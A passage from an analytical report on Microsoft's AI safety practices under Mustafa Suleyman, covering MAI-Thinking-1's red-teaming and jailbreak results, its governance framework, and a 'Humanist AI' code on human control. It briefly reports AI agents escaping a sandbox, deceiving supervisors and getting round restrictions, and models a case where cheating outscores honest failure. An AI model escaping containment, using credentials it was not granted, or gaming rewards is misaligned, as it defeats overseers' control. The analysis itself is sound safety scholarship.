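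The November essay was a public statement of principles, while the March messages explained new reporting lines to employees who already knew about those principles. Leaving safety out of the March messages is therefore weak evidence that Suleyman had stopped caring about it. The list of aims is better evidence, because it suggests how Nadella would judge his work. An executive asked to raise scores and cut costs has to defend any safety measure that lowers scores or raises costs.

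Suleyman also wrote that he had come to Microsoft with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". However, Microsoft hired him in 2024 to run consumer products, and its contract with OpenAI at the time ruled out such a project. He may have privately hoped that the contract would change, but neither he nor Microsoft publicly described that mission in March 2024.

The change moved Suleyman's authority from responsible AI towards frontier safety. He lost direct control of the consumer product whose chatbots could encourage dependence or claim feelings, the harms he had written about most in 2025. He gained more time for decisions about which models Microsoft trains, what they learn and when they are ready for release. From March 2026, his influence on safety should therefore appear mainly in how Microsoft tests its own models.

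### How Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI built safety into the training of MAI-Thinking-1. During reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Automated judges checked whether each answer broke Microsoft's policies. Any answer that did received the lowest possible reward, however well written it was. Microsoft AI found that 87.8 per cent of the answers that broke its policies still scored at least 3 with a separate model that predicted people's preferences. Averaging the scores could therefore have let good writing make up for a dangerous answer.

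They also penalised refusals of harmless requests. In its announcement, Microsoft AI presented this as part of putting people first, arguing that a model that refuses legitimate requests in the name of safety isn't serving anyone. This is sensible, because users tend to abandon or work around a model that refuses too much. But it shows that "humanist" can be used to justify fewer restrictions as well as more.

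Each candidate for release had to pass a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse than the previous accepted version. Microsoft AI set the pass mark by comparing the training recipes it had tried and looking for the point at which further safety gains caused too many unnecessary refusals or too much loss of quality. It defined the threshold relative to what those recipes could achieve, arguing correctly that a fixed number would become outdated as methods improved.

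A relative threshold is less suited to severe risks. It can identify the safest good model Microsoft currently knows how to build, but it cannot show that the model is safe enough to release. If every recipe produced a dangerous model, one could still pass. The method also limits how much quality Microsoft will give up for safety. In November 2025 Suleyman had promised to sacrifice some capability for control, but the report gives no example of an ability the team removed or held back for that reason.

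Before release, Microsoft AI's own red teamers ran 15 rounds of attacks, covering more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas. Each scenario lasted 5 to 10 turns of conversation so that the tester could keep pushing after a refusal. Framing requests as fiction was an especially common way to get harmful material about self-harm, and Microsoft AI added such cases to the training data. Across the problems it prioritised, the rate of successful attacks fell by about 22 per cent between the version before these fixes and the final one, so roughly 78 of every 100 previously successful attacks would still have worked. Microsoft AI did not publish the starting rates, which makes it unclear how serious the remaining problems were.

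Microsoft's company-wide AI red team and outside firms that the report does not name also tested the model. Microsoft AI calls this testing independent, but the company-wide red team is independent only of Suleyman's division. These testers found that the model gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. The division's own testers were likely to miss this fault because they worked mostly in English. Microsoft AI responded with safety training in the six languages, which closed much of the gap.

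Microsoft AI also compared the model with its rivals on about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model break its rules. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single simple disguise | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Several disguises combined | 17.6 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
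| Attacks that adapt to the model's answers | 26.8 | 32.3 | 25.1 | 26.4 |

By this measure the model was about as resistant as its competitors, which were tested with their companies' safety filters on. However, Microsoft AI designed the comparison and had trained its model against some of the same kinds of attack, so the model could do worse against new ones. An attacker who kept adjusting the prompt still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

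The biggest omission in frontier safety is structured testing for dangerous capabilities, which measures what a model can do when someone tries to use it for harm, such as whether it would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Microsoft AI wrote that such tests were "out of scope for this release". It did test how the model handled requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that it balanced safety and helpfulness better than Sonnet 4.6. But those tests measure only whether the model refuses, not how much help it could give an attacker who got past the refusal, which the jailbreak results suggest is possible.

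Microsoft could reply that MAI-Thinking-1 did not need these tests because stronger models were already available. It scored 46 per cent on a test of computer use through typed commands, against 65.4 per cent for Opus 4.6, and also trailed Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions. That argument is reasonable for this model but will not work for one that leads the field, and by October 2026 Suleyman was telling employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Dangerous-capability tests would also provide the most useful results for the disclosures to third parties that he had proposed to Herrera.

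Microsoft AI's internal red teamers also did not test tool use, although the company sells the model for coding work in which it edits files and runs programs. Outside testers covered part of this gap by examining code misuse and cyberattacks. None of this appears in Microsoft AI's shorter *MAI-thinking-1 model card*. Its entry on safety techniques mentions humanist principles and refers readers to the technical report, and its entry on acceptable use states that the provider has not supplied the information.

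Suleyman's public position has since become stricter. In January 2026 he put containment ahead of alignment. After a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of an unreleased model, Suleyman called safety and alignment "the only thing that matters", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*. On 30 November 2026 he told Axios in an interview that "if we can't align it we should not build ...", as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported.

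Microsoft would need a way to measure alignment before it could apply that rule. The safety sections of the MAI-Thinking-1 report cover harmful requests, jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals. They don't describe any test of whether the model would deceive the people supervising it or try to get around restrictions while using tools, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

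## What Microsoft's written safety rules require

Microsoft has two main sets of written rules on severe AI risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, covers how the company tests its most capable models and when it must hold one back. The framework can already stop a release, but it has no threshold for loss of control. The Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Suleyman's division published as a draft in September 2026, covers how Microsoft's own models should behave. The draft has detailed rules on human control, but Microsoft has not yet trained a model on it.

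Written rules require few resources until employees carry them out by running tests, judging the results and telling product managers when a launch must wait. The framework sets no minimum for testers, budget or computing power, so the work it creates depends on which models it covers and what triggers a closer look.

### Which models the framework covers

In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made voluntary commitments on frontier safety, with the support of several governments. Microsoft wrote a framework to carry out its part. The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), tracked three dangerous abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and completing expert-level work without people (advanced autonomy). The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026),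 added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its change log links the update to new rules in the European Union, New York and California.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, reviews any change to the framework before the company adopts it. The framework therefore belongs to the central programme that survived the 2023 cuts, not to Suleyman's division. Microsoft has promised to discuss improvements at least once a year and to publish material revisions within 30 days.

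The framework applies to any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act. It also applies when Microsoft retrains a model, its own or another company's, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure for another company's model, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An OpenAI model that Microsoft puts into Copilot with light changes would therefore probably fall outside the framework. Its safety checks would come from OpenAI, any joint review such as the Deployment Safety Board, and Microsoft's central pre-release process for its AI products.

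Some of Microsoft's own models may fall outside it too. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter in use and every token of training text. MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion parameters at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens, so its main training run took roughly

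*6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴*

operations, or a little under two thirds of the European threshold. Later stages of training added to this, so the estimate does not settle the matter. But if the total stayed below the line, the framework may not have required Microsoft AI to test the model for dangerous capabilities, which would help explain why it treated those tests as out of scope. The stronger base model that Suleyman described to employees in October is more likely to be covered.

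### How a model gets its risk level

The first step is a screening that Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment. It uses public-style benchmarks to measure six general abilities:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- reasoning over long texts;
- spatial understanding;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

Microsoft runs the screening during the main training run, after it, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent on it, because a test that every strong model passes cannot show which one is more capable. Microsoft therefore has to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve.

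A model that stays in service for two years would go through about eight screenings. Software can do most of this work, so screening needs few people. The work that needs more people starts only when a model shows "frontier capabilities", and the framework doesn't specify what score counts as showing them. A small team could meet the framework's requirements if Microsoft sets a high threshold, but a low one would require a much larger team.

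The screening also suits general models better than specialised ones, because a model trained mainly for biology or cyber defence could have modest general reasoning and still be dangerous in its own field. Suleyman said in an interview in The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026) that building technology for particular fields was keeping Microsoft's costs low. Microsoft intends to screen for the dangerous abilities directly once the tests for them improve, but for now it relies on the general benchmarks.

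A model that triggers the second step gets a deeper assessment. Testers attack the model and measure what it can do, and they must record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. They also try to bring out its full ability by retraining it for the dangerous task, giving it tools or having several copies work together. Their effort should reflect the resources of the attackers Microsoft is worried about. This is the closest the framework comes to a rule on safety spending, because imitating a lone criminal costs fairly little, while imitating a government weapons programme could take a large team and a lot of computing power.

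The testers then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each ability. Microsoft may release models rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. The table summarises the upper three levels.

| Ability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or a person with some scientific training meaningful help with a known one | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
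| Cyberattacks | Automates parts of simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled person | Gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or lets well-funded experts defeat hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Does software tasks worth a few hours of human work but needs help with complex errors | Does general tasks worth several days of work, or most coding tasks as well as an expert | Automates the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

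The high and critical levels for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks all depend on the word "meaningful", which the framework does not define in numbers. Microsoft argues that it needs flexible thresholds while the science of measuring these risks is young. That is reasonable, but flexible thresholds leave more room for argument when a launch date is close.

The rating also depends on how much the model adds to tools people can already get, including models anyone can download. If another company releases a model that gives a science graduate substantial help with a known weapon, a Microsoft model with the same ability would then add little, so it could get a lower rating than before that release. Holding back that one model would prevent little harm, but if every company reasons this way, each dangerous release makes the next one easier to approve.

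Two of the thresholds bear directly on Suleyman's plans. Expert-level coding is enough for a high rating on autonomy, and in November he presented MAI Code 2, a programming model that Microsoft says almost matches its rivals. AI that automates AI research is rated critical. Suleyman told Axios in 2025 that his team was pursuing recursive self-improvement, which would produce a critical model if it fully succeeded.

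Microsoft's framework sets no thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that it was still researching how to test for these risks before release and how much risk to accept. The advanced autonomy thresholds cover part of the gap, because a model usually needs some ability to work alone before it can escape control. However, they measure what a model can do, and a highly capable model may still accept a shutdown command.

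### Safeguards and the final decision

If a model gets a high or critical rating, Microsoft must protect it from theft and reduce the harm it could do in use. For a high rating, the framework calls for security that would stop most criminal groups and insiders. This includes encrypting the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tightly limiting who can reach them and simulating attempts to steal them. For a critical rating, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The company acknowledges that it needs more investment and better methods before it could secure such a model effectively.

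The safeguards in use include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, documenting its limits for customers, monitoring for abuse and releasing it first to trusted users. Refusals are the least reliable of these, since attackers who adapted their prompts got past MAI-Thinking-1 about a quarter of the time in Microsoft AI's tests. Restricting access does not depend on refusals, and Microsoft plans to offer the cybersecurity model it announced in November only to a limited group of customers, according to The Korea Times. The framework also requires Microsoft to publish the risk classification of any model it covers, so a published rating for the cybersecurity model would show outsiders how the rules work in practice.

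Testers then assess the model again, and it must be rated low or medium. If Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it "will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. This is the strongest promise in the framework because it covers building a model as well as releasing it. But the framework does not specify who may order a pause in development, which matters most when the model's builders and testers disagree.

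The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on releasing a model. They receive the ratings and a recommendation with reasons for believing that the risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model could do. The framework does not name these officers or bar them from delegating the decision to someone in the division that built the model. It does require that, at an earlier stage, internal experts from outside the development team decide whether to bring in external testers.

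The written rules give safety staff more power than the ethics and society team had, since that team could object to a product but not hold it back. If a tester rates a model high under the framework, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the process, and employees can report problems anonymously. A case in which a rating delayed a model would show that this power is real, but Microsoft does not appear to have published one.

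METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company policies, including Microsoft's framework. It looked for components it had earlier found in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, such as capability thresholds that would require new safeguards. The comparison shows which components the policies share but doesn't score their quality, so it can't be used to rank them. It also predates the 2026 revision of Microsoft's framework. In 2025, Microsoft had thresholds for all three abilities it tracked. It now tracks five abilities but has thresholds for only three.

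Microsoft also described the framework in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies report how they manage AI risk. The submission repeats the three original abilities and the rule that models of low or medium risk may go ahead with safeguards. It makes Microsoft's claims easier to compare with other companies' claims, but it is not an outside assessment.

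### Who can instruct a model under the Humanist AI Code

The Humanist AI Code of Conduct is a 37-page document for the teams that train Microsoft's models and for the people and organisations that use them. Microsoft AI published it on 14 September 2026 after five or six months of development, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI*. Work therefore began between mid-March and mid-April, about when Microsoft moved Suleyman from Copilot to model building. Microsoft cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason for urgency, but the July attack on Hugging Face came too late to have prompted the project.

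Microsoft AI consulted business leaders and specialists in AI, law, ethics, philosophy, linguistics and public policy, and held focus groups with members of the public, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The code of conduct is separate from Microsoft's similarly named rules for business customers who use its AI services.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* describes a fixed order of authority in which the code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds a service on the model), and then the user's instructions. If a bank told a model to discuss only banking, a customer could get shorter answers from it but not help with a novel. Neither the bank nor the customer could switch off the two groups of rules that Microsoft calls the Absolute Constraints and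 the Human Control Requirements.

The Absolute Constraints prohibit help with:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- making or modifying other weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- harmful manipulation on a large scale;
- sexual abuse or exploitation of children;
- malicious deepfakes;
- unlawful or mass surveillance of civilians;
- violence, terrorism or persecution.

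Most requests are far from these limits. For the rest, the model should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the downside of refusing a legitimate request. It should consider how many people the harm could affect, whether anyone could undo it, and how directly the answer would contribute to it.

It is hard to keep a constraint absolute in cybersecurity. The code permits authorised defensive work, including finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and building a proof of concept for an attack. Attackers need many of the same skills, so the model has to rely on evidence about who is asking and why. Microsoft AI also accepts that some organisations in defence, public safety and dual-use science may need abilities that ordinary settings do not provide. The approval process for those organisations could matter as much as the constraint, because whoever runs it decides who gets the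 more dangerous version of the model.

The Human Control Requirements cover the model's conduct. A model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must stay within its authorised task, use only the access the task needs, and stop when its authorisation expires. It must not set its own goals, gain extra access, get around restrictions in its environment or hide records of its actions from human auditors. These rules address loss of control much more directly than the framework does, and they match Suleyman's preference for containment.

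Microsoft has also committed to keeping its models' written reasoning and the messages between AI agents plainly understandable to humans, so that researchers or automated systems can monitor them, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). People could not read everything that large groups of agents write, so Microsoft would have to rely on automated monitors and pay for the computing power they use.

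### A task that a model can finish only by breaking a rule

According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model should fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking Microsoft's rules. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a payroll program before midnight, and the user tells it to do whatever it takes. The agent finds that the repair requires changing a database it has no permission to edit, but an administrator's password is in an old file.

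The user's instruction comes last in the order of authority and cannot override the ban on gaining extra access. The agent should therefore not use the password, report what is blocking the repair and let the deadline pass. Someone with the right authority could then grant access or make the change. Employees might be paid late, but Microsoft accepts harms like this in exchange for control.

In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that followed Microsoft's code would have stayed in its sealed environment and accepted a lower benchmark score. Tom's Guide reports that breaking the rules would count as failure, so an agent could not justify an escape by pointing to the result.

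Writing this rule down will not make a model follow it, because training rewards have to favour the same behaviour. Suppose that a finished task earns a reward of 1 and an honest failure earns *r*. A rule-breaking success earns 1 if nobody notices and −*L* if the monitors catch it, which they do with probability *q*. Breaking the rule then earns more on average than failing honestly when

*q < (1 − r) / (1 + L)*.

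If honest failure and detected cheating both score zero (*r* = 0 and *L* = 0), cheating has the higher expected score unless the monitors catch every case. If honest failure scores half a point and detected cheating loses a full point, cheating has the higher expected score only when the monitors catch fewer than a quarter of cases. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why Microsoft needs good detection and some reward for stopping. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI gave the lowest possible reward to answers that broke its policies. That would discourage cheating on tasks only if an honest failure scored higher.

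### The first evaluations

Microsoft AI has started a programme called Humanist AI Evaluations to measure whether models behave as the code intends. According to InfoCom, the first method covers 15 basic behaviours, including transparency and support for people's autonomy. Testers break each behaviour into smaller characteristics and score responses on each characteristic. This makes a vague aim easier to check, because two people are more likely to agree on whether a model admitted it was an AI than on whether it respected human dignity.

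In one scenario, a user looks for an emotional bond, and the model should make clear that it is artificial. In another, a user wants the model to make a high-stakes personal decision and carry it out, and the model should decline. In a third, the model should stop a partly completed file transfer without moving the transferred files back, because nobody has authorised it to reverse the work. Other scenarios test whether the model makes unsupported claims about causes or offers false reassurance.

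These tests are useful for evaluating a chatbot but less so for an agent. The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft AI generated with MAI-Thinking-1. A good answer about a file transfer in a conversation does not prove that an agent with real access would stop. Examples from one of Microsoft's own models may also miss situations that the model handles badly. Microsoft acknowledges that the behaviours can conflict with one another and that researchers have not settled how to measure human wellbeing.

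The code also calls for red teaming and for reviews before and after release, which Microsoft would have to arrange. Help Net Security mentions no score a model must reach before release, whereas the framework requires a rating of medium or lower. Microsoft intends the code to work alongside the framework where both apply. The code could fill part of the framework's gap on loss of control if it made some of the 15 behaviours, especially stopping on command, a condition of release.

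### A draft for models from 2027

Microsoft AI has not trained its current models on the code and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* quotes Microsoft describing the code as a "north star" and not a guarantee of how its models behave now. Microsoft also concedes that written objectives cannot ensure alignment by themselves and that models may behave differently in new or ambiguous situations.

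The code will apply only to MAI models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*. It would not protect customers who use Microsoft products that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models. Its reach will therefore depend on how quickly Microsoft replaces those models with its own.

The consultation ran for six weeks, so it closed around 26 October. Microsoft AI asked how to define "human flourishing" precisely enough to evaluate, which passages were too loose to test and how the rules should work when several agents interact. It also asked how the industry could keep accelerating while keeping the necessary safety limits. Microsoft promised to publish what it learned and a revised code by the end of 2026, but neither appears to have come out by the end of November. Comparing the original and revised codes will show whether the public comments made any rules stricter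 or easier to test.

Microsoft presented the coding and cybersecurity models, and new models for images and transcription, at its Ignite conference on 17 November. Suleyman told Reuters there that his top priority was preventing harmful actions and ensuring that AI behaves as intended, The Korea Times reported. Microsoft announced these models before the code was due to guide development, so their safety depends on the company's existing rules and tests.

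### Coordination with other companies in autumn 2026

Microsoft published the code two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models. Amodei also promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The day before the code came out, Nadella expressed support for Amodei's concern about the pace of AI, according to Digital Trends. Nadella has more power over Microsoft's plans than any other executive, but his opinion does not commit the company to slowing development.

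Suleyman was more cautious about evaluators. He told Herrera that a neutral organisation would be difficult to find and that AI labs still had to agree on what the work would involve, when it would begin and how regulators would fit in. In the same interview, he would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any safety pact.

Microsoft's framework already allows outside testers, but Microsoft's own experts decide when a model needs them, and some outsiders may only review tests that Microsoft has already run. An evaluator with an employee's access could look for problems that the company had not thought to test or did not want to discuss. Accepting such an evaluator would change who holds authority over safety more than anything in the code would.

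On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit listed the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft was not on the list, but its absence is hard to interpret without knowing whether the White House invited it. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft already has internal audit and a board committee that oversees responsible AI. Signing would have given outsiders another public promise to hold Microsoft to, but it might not have added any safety staff.

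At Ignite, Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, including Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars. The participants plan to develop open standards that would let a company reconstruct what an AI agent did between receiving a request and producing a result. Microsoft also plans to add the initiative's results to Microsoft AI, Copilot and Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, so that customers can use the records of agents' actions in their own security systems.

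This could make the code's ban on hidden actions easier to enforce, since auditors need a reliable record that does not depend on the agent's own account. It also helps Microsoft sell agents to businesses that worry about losing control of them. The announced plans cover how organisations monitor AI after deploying it. They do not include the disclosure of model capabilities or the limits on the pace of development that Suleyman had called for in September.

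## Separating Suleyman's effect from other causes

Suleyman's effect on safety at Microsoft is the difference between what the company has devoted to safety since March 2024 and what it would have devoted without him, and nobody can observe the latter. Both of Microsoft's published headcounts are for 2023, before he arrived, and several other causes could have produced the changes that followed his arrival. Changes to his own division's written rules are the easiest to credit to him, while changes in staff, money and computing power are much harder to credit to anyone.

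### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Write the effect as

*E = Y₁ − Y₀*,

where *Y₁* is the safety allocation Microsoft actually made and *Y₀* is the counterfactual, the allocation it would have made without him. A before-and-after comparison puts an earlier allocation in place of *Y₀*. That works when nothing else changes in between, which is a fair assumption for a lamp and its switch but not for a company in the middle of an AI boom.

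March 2023, when Microsoft eliminated the ethics and society team, is a poor baseline for measuring Suleyman's effect. Microsoft made that cut a year before it hired him, and the executives who made it were not the ones who later worked for him. The team worked on harms from products, while his warnings mostly concern severe risks from the models themselves. Starting the comparison there would also credit him with growth that came before he arrived, because the responsible AI headcount rose from about 350 to over 400 in 2023.

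Starting the comparison in February 2024 would be better, but hiring Suleyman could itself have resulted from an earlier decision by Nadella to give safety more weight. Nadella's stated reasons for the hire were commercial, which makes this unlikely for 2024. Separating cause from result is harder for the superintelligence team. The Executive Brief's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says superintelligence is near, but Microsoft must stand alone*, a summary of an interview, quotes Suleyman calling the change of direction "Satya's decision as well as Amy, Brad, and many other people". He presumably meant Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and Brad Smith. If so, the same executives caused both the new model-building effort and the safety work that came with it.

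Suleyman's authority also changed over time, so his possible effects begin at different dates. He could change Copilot starting in March 2024, but he could not change how Microsoft trained its largest models until October 2025, when its contract with OpenAI allowed it to build them. He stopped running Copilot in March 2026. Foley reported that Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team by August 2026, so some later decisions about its models may be Farhadi's.

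### Asking how likely each change was without him

A single company can still provide evidence about cause if one looks at particular changes and asks how likely each would have been in his absence. In symbols,

*odds after = odds before × P(change | he had an influence) / P(change | he had none)*.

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the change provides almost no evidence either way.

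Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. The company had already promised such a document, so the chance of publication was perhaps 95 per cent with or without Suleyman's influence. Because the chance was the same either way, the framework's publication doesn't help to judge his effect.

By contrast, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct shows signs of Suleyman's influence. Its name comes from his slogan, its emphasis on human control matches his earlier writing, and it covers only models from his division. Suppose Microsoft had a 60 per cent chance of publishing something like it with his influence and a 10 per cent chance without. A reader who began with even odds that he influenced the code should then raise them to six to one, or about 86 per cent. These probabilities are only illustrative. The 10 per cent may be too low, because Anthropic had published its constitution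 for Claude that January and another head of model-building might have copied the idea.

The same document is weak evidence that he increased safety resources. A small group can write a code in a few months, so Microsoft could easily have published it without hiring more safety testers.

### Projecting the headcount

Microsoft's responsible AI staff grew from 350 in May 2023 to 400 at the end of the year, or about 7 people a month. If growth had continued at that rate, the company would have had about 485 at the end of 2024. This is a crude estimate of what would have happened without Suleyman, and only a later count clearly above or below it would suggest that something changed after he arrived.

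The projection is fragile because it stretches seven months of data over a much longer period. If *N₁* is the May count, *N₂* the December count and *m* the number of months after December, the projected count is

*N₂ + (m/7)(N₂ − N₁)*.

For the end of 2024, *m* is 12 and the formula becomes roughly *2.7N₂ − 1.7N₁*, so an error of 10 people in the December count moves the projection by about 27. An error of that size is possible because the December count could have been as high as 408.

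The table shows how the answer depends on ordinary choices. Crampton gave her figure on 1 May, so it is reasonable to count eight months to the end of December. Growth could also have continued by a steady percentage instead of a steady number. The projections are rounded to the nearest five.

| Assumption about 2023 | End of 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 to 400 in seven months, same number each month | 485 | 615 |
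| 350 to 400 in eight months, same number each month | 475 | 590 |
| 350 to 408 in seven months, same number each month | 505 | 655 |
| 350 to 400 in seven months, same percentage each month | 505 | 710 |
| 350 to 408 in seven months, same percentage each month | 530 | 785 |

A count of 500 at the end of 2024 would have been consistent with all of these projections, so outsiders could not have used it to judge Suleyman's effect. By June 2026 the projections differ by almost 200 people. Growth may well have slowed, and allowing for that would widen the gap. In 2023 Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into many products at once and had just promised to hire more responsible AI staff, so that year's pace was probably unusual.

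A straight line also fits any two points exactly, so two counts give no way to measure how much the number normally varies around its trend. One would need more yearly counts, such as ten, to judge whether a jump of 60 people was unusual.

The total is also a poor measure of Suleyman's effect. If he had persuaded Microsoft to add 20 specialists in severe risks in 2024, that could have been a large increase in frontier safety staff, but the total would have risen only from 485 to 505, which is within the range the table allows.

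### The other causes, by date

Each cause below could have changed Microsoft's safety work whoever ran Microsoft AI.

| Date | Cause | What it could change by itself |
|---|---|---|
| From early 2023 | Rapid launches of generative AI products | More reviews, and probably more reviewers |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul | A published policy on severe risks |
| From August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act, then state laws in the US | Documentation, testing and reporting |
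| October 2025 | Revised OpenAI contract | More in-house safety work and many more model builders |
| July to October 2026 | Attacks and escapes by AI agents | Containment, monitoring and public promises |
| October 2026 | Buyout offer to Microsoft staff | A smaller workforce, and a different safety share |

The Seoul commitments explain Microsoft's safety framework almost completely. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates from 21 May 2024, two months after Suleyman's arrival. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Microsoft published its framework that month. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants* (2024) cited Brad Smith, not Suleyman, on the commitments.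 Crampton also reported to Smith.

Suleyman sat on the Senior Leadership Team and could have argued for signing the Seoul commitments. But Microsoft had made the White House commitments and helped found the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, before it hired him, so it would very likely have signed in Seoul without him.

The effect of regulation is easiest to see in documents. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rewrote its Responsible AI Standard. It published a summary of the training data for MAI-Image-1, an image generator from Suleyman's division, ahead of a Californian law that requires such summaries. It also published a model card under the EU's code of practice. The law gave any head of the division a reason to publish these two documents,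 so they don't necessarily show that Suleyman is safety-minded.

Microsoft gave regulation and internal and external feedback as reasons for revising the framework in early 2026. The revision added loss of control, the risk Suleyman talks about most, which might suggest his influence. But Microsoft wrote that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so by its own account the revision described existing practice more fully and did not require new work.

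The change to the OpenAI contract is the most serious confounder for frontier safety because it happened at almost the same time as Suleyman gained authority over large models. Once Microsoft could train its own large models, it had to run its own refusal training, jailbreak tests and red teaming, whoever was in charge. The 15 rounds of attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 show that Microsoft AI took on this work, but they can't show that it did more than it would have under another competent manager.

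The contract also came during a rush across the AI industry. Goldman and Kahn noted that Meta had renamed its AI effort Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, five months before Suleyman announced his team, and Axios interpreted his announcement as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race. Competition therefore explains why Microsoft set up such a team in 2025. Suleyman's influence is more likely to show in what the team refused to build or release.

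Work on the code of conduct began by mid-April, before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so those incidents cannot explain why it started. The incidents could explain why other executives supported the code and why it attracted so much attention. Herrera said the release followed days of upheaval, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

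The incidents also changed what Nadella said. In a post on 10 October, he wrote that developers must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. He said an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut it down mid-task, which he compared to an emergency brake. The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan* (2026) lists his other proposals, including prompt disclosure of incidents, independent audits, and controls outside the model. He also wanted tamper-proof records for reconstructing a result without relying on the model's own account.

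Nadella's post is close to what Suleyman had argued in January, when he put containment ahead of alignment. If Suleyman persuaded Nadella, that would be Suleyman's most important effect on safety at Microsoft, because Nadella controls far more money and staff. But two other explanations fit equally well. Nadella may have drawn the lesson from the attacks themselves, or from computer security, where organisations have long planned for trusted employees who turn hostile. The post's title, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", points to the security explanation. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* noted that the post announced no product or company policy, though Microsoft's initiative on records of agents' actions, announced in November, does follow one of the post's proposals.

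The buyouts will distort any headcount Microsoft publishes from now on. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, reported the offer on 26 October and noted that Microsoft was cutting costs while spending billions on data centres. Mint's *Microsoft buyouts* reports that about 66,000 people received the offer. Microsoft gave them until 9 December to decide, and those who accept will leave on 31 December.

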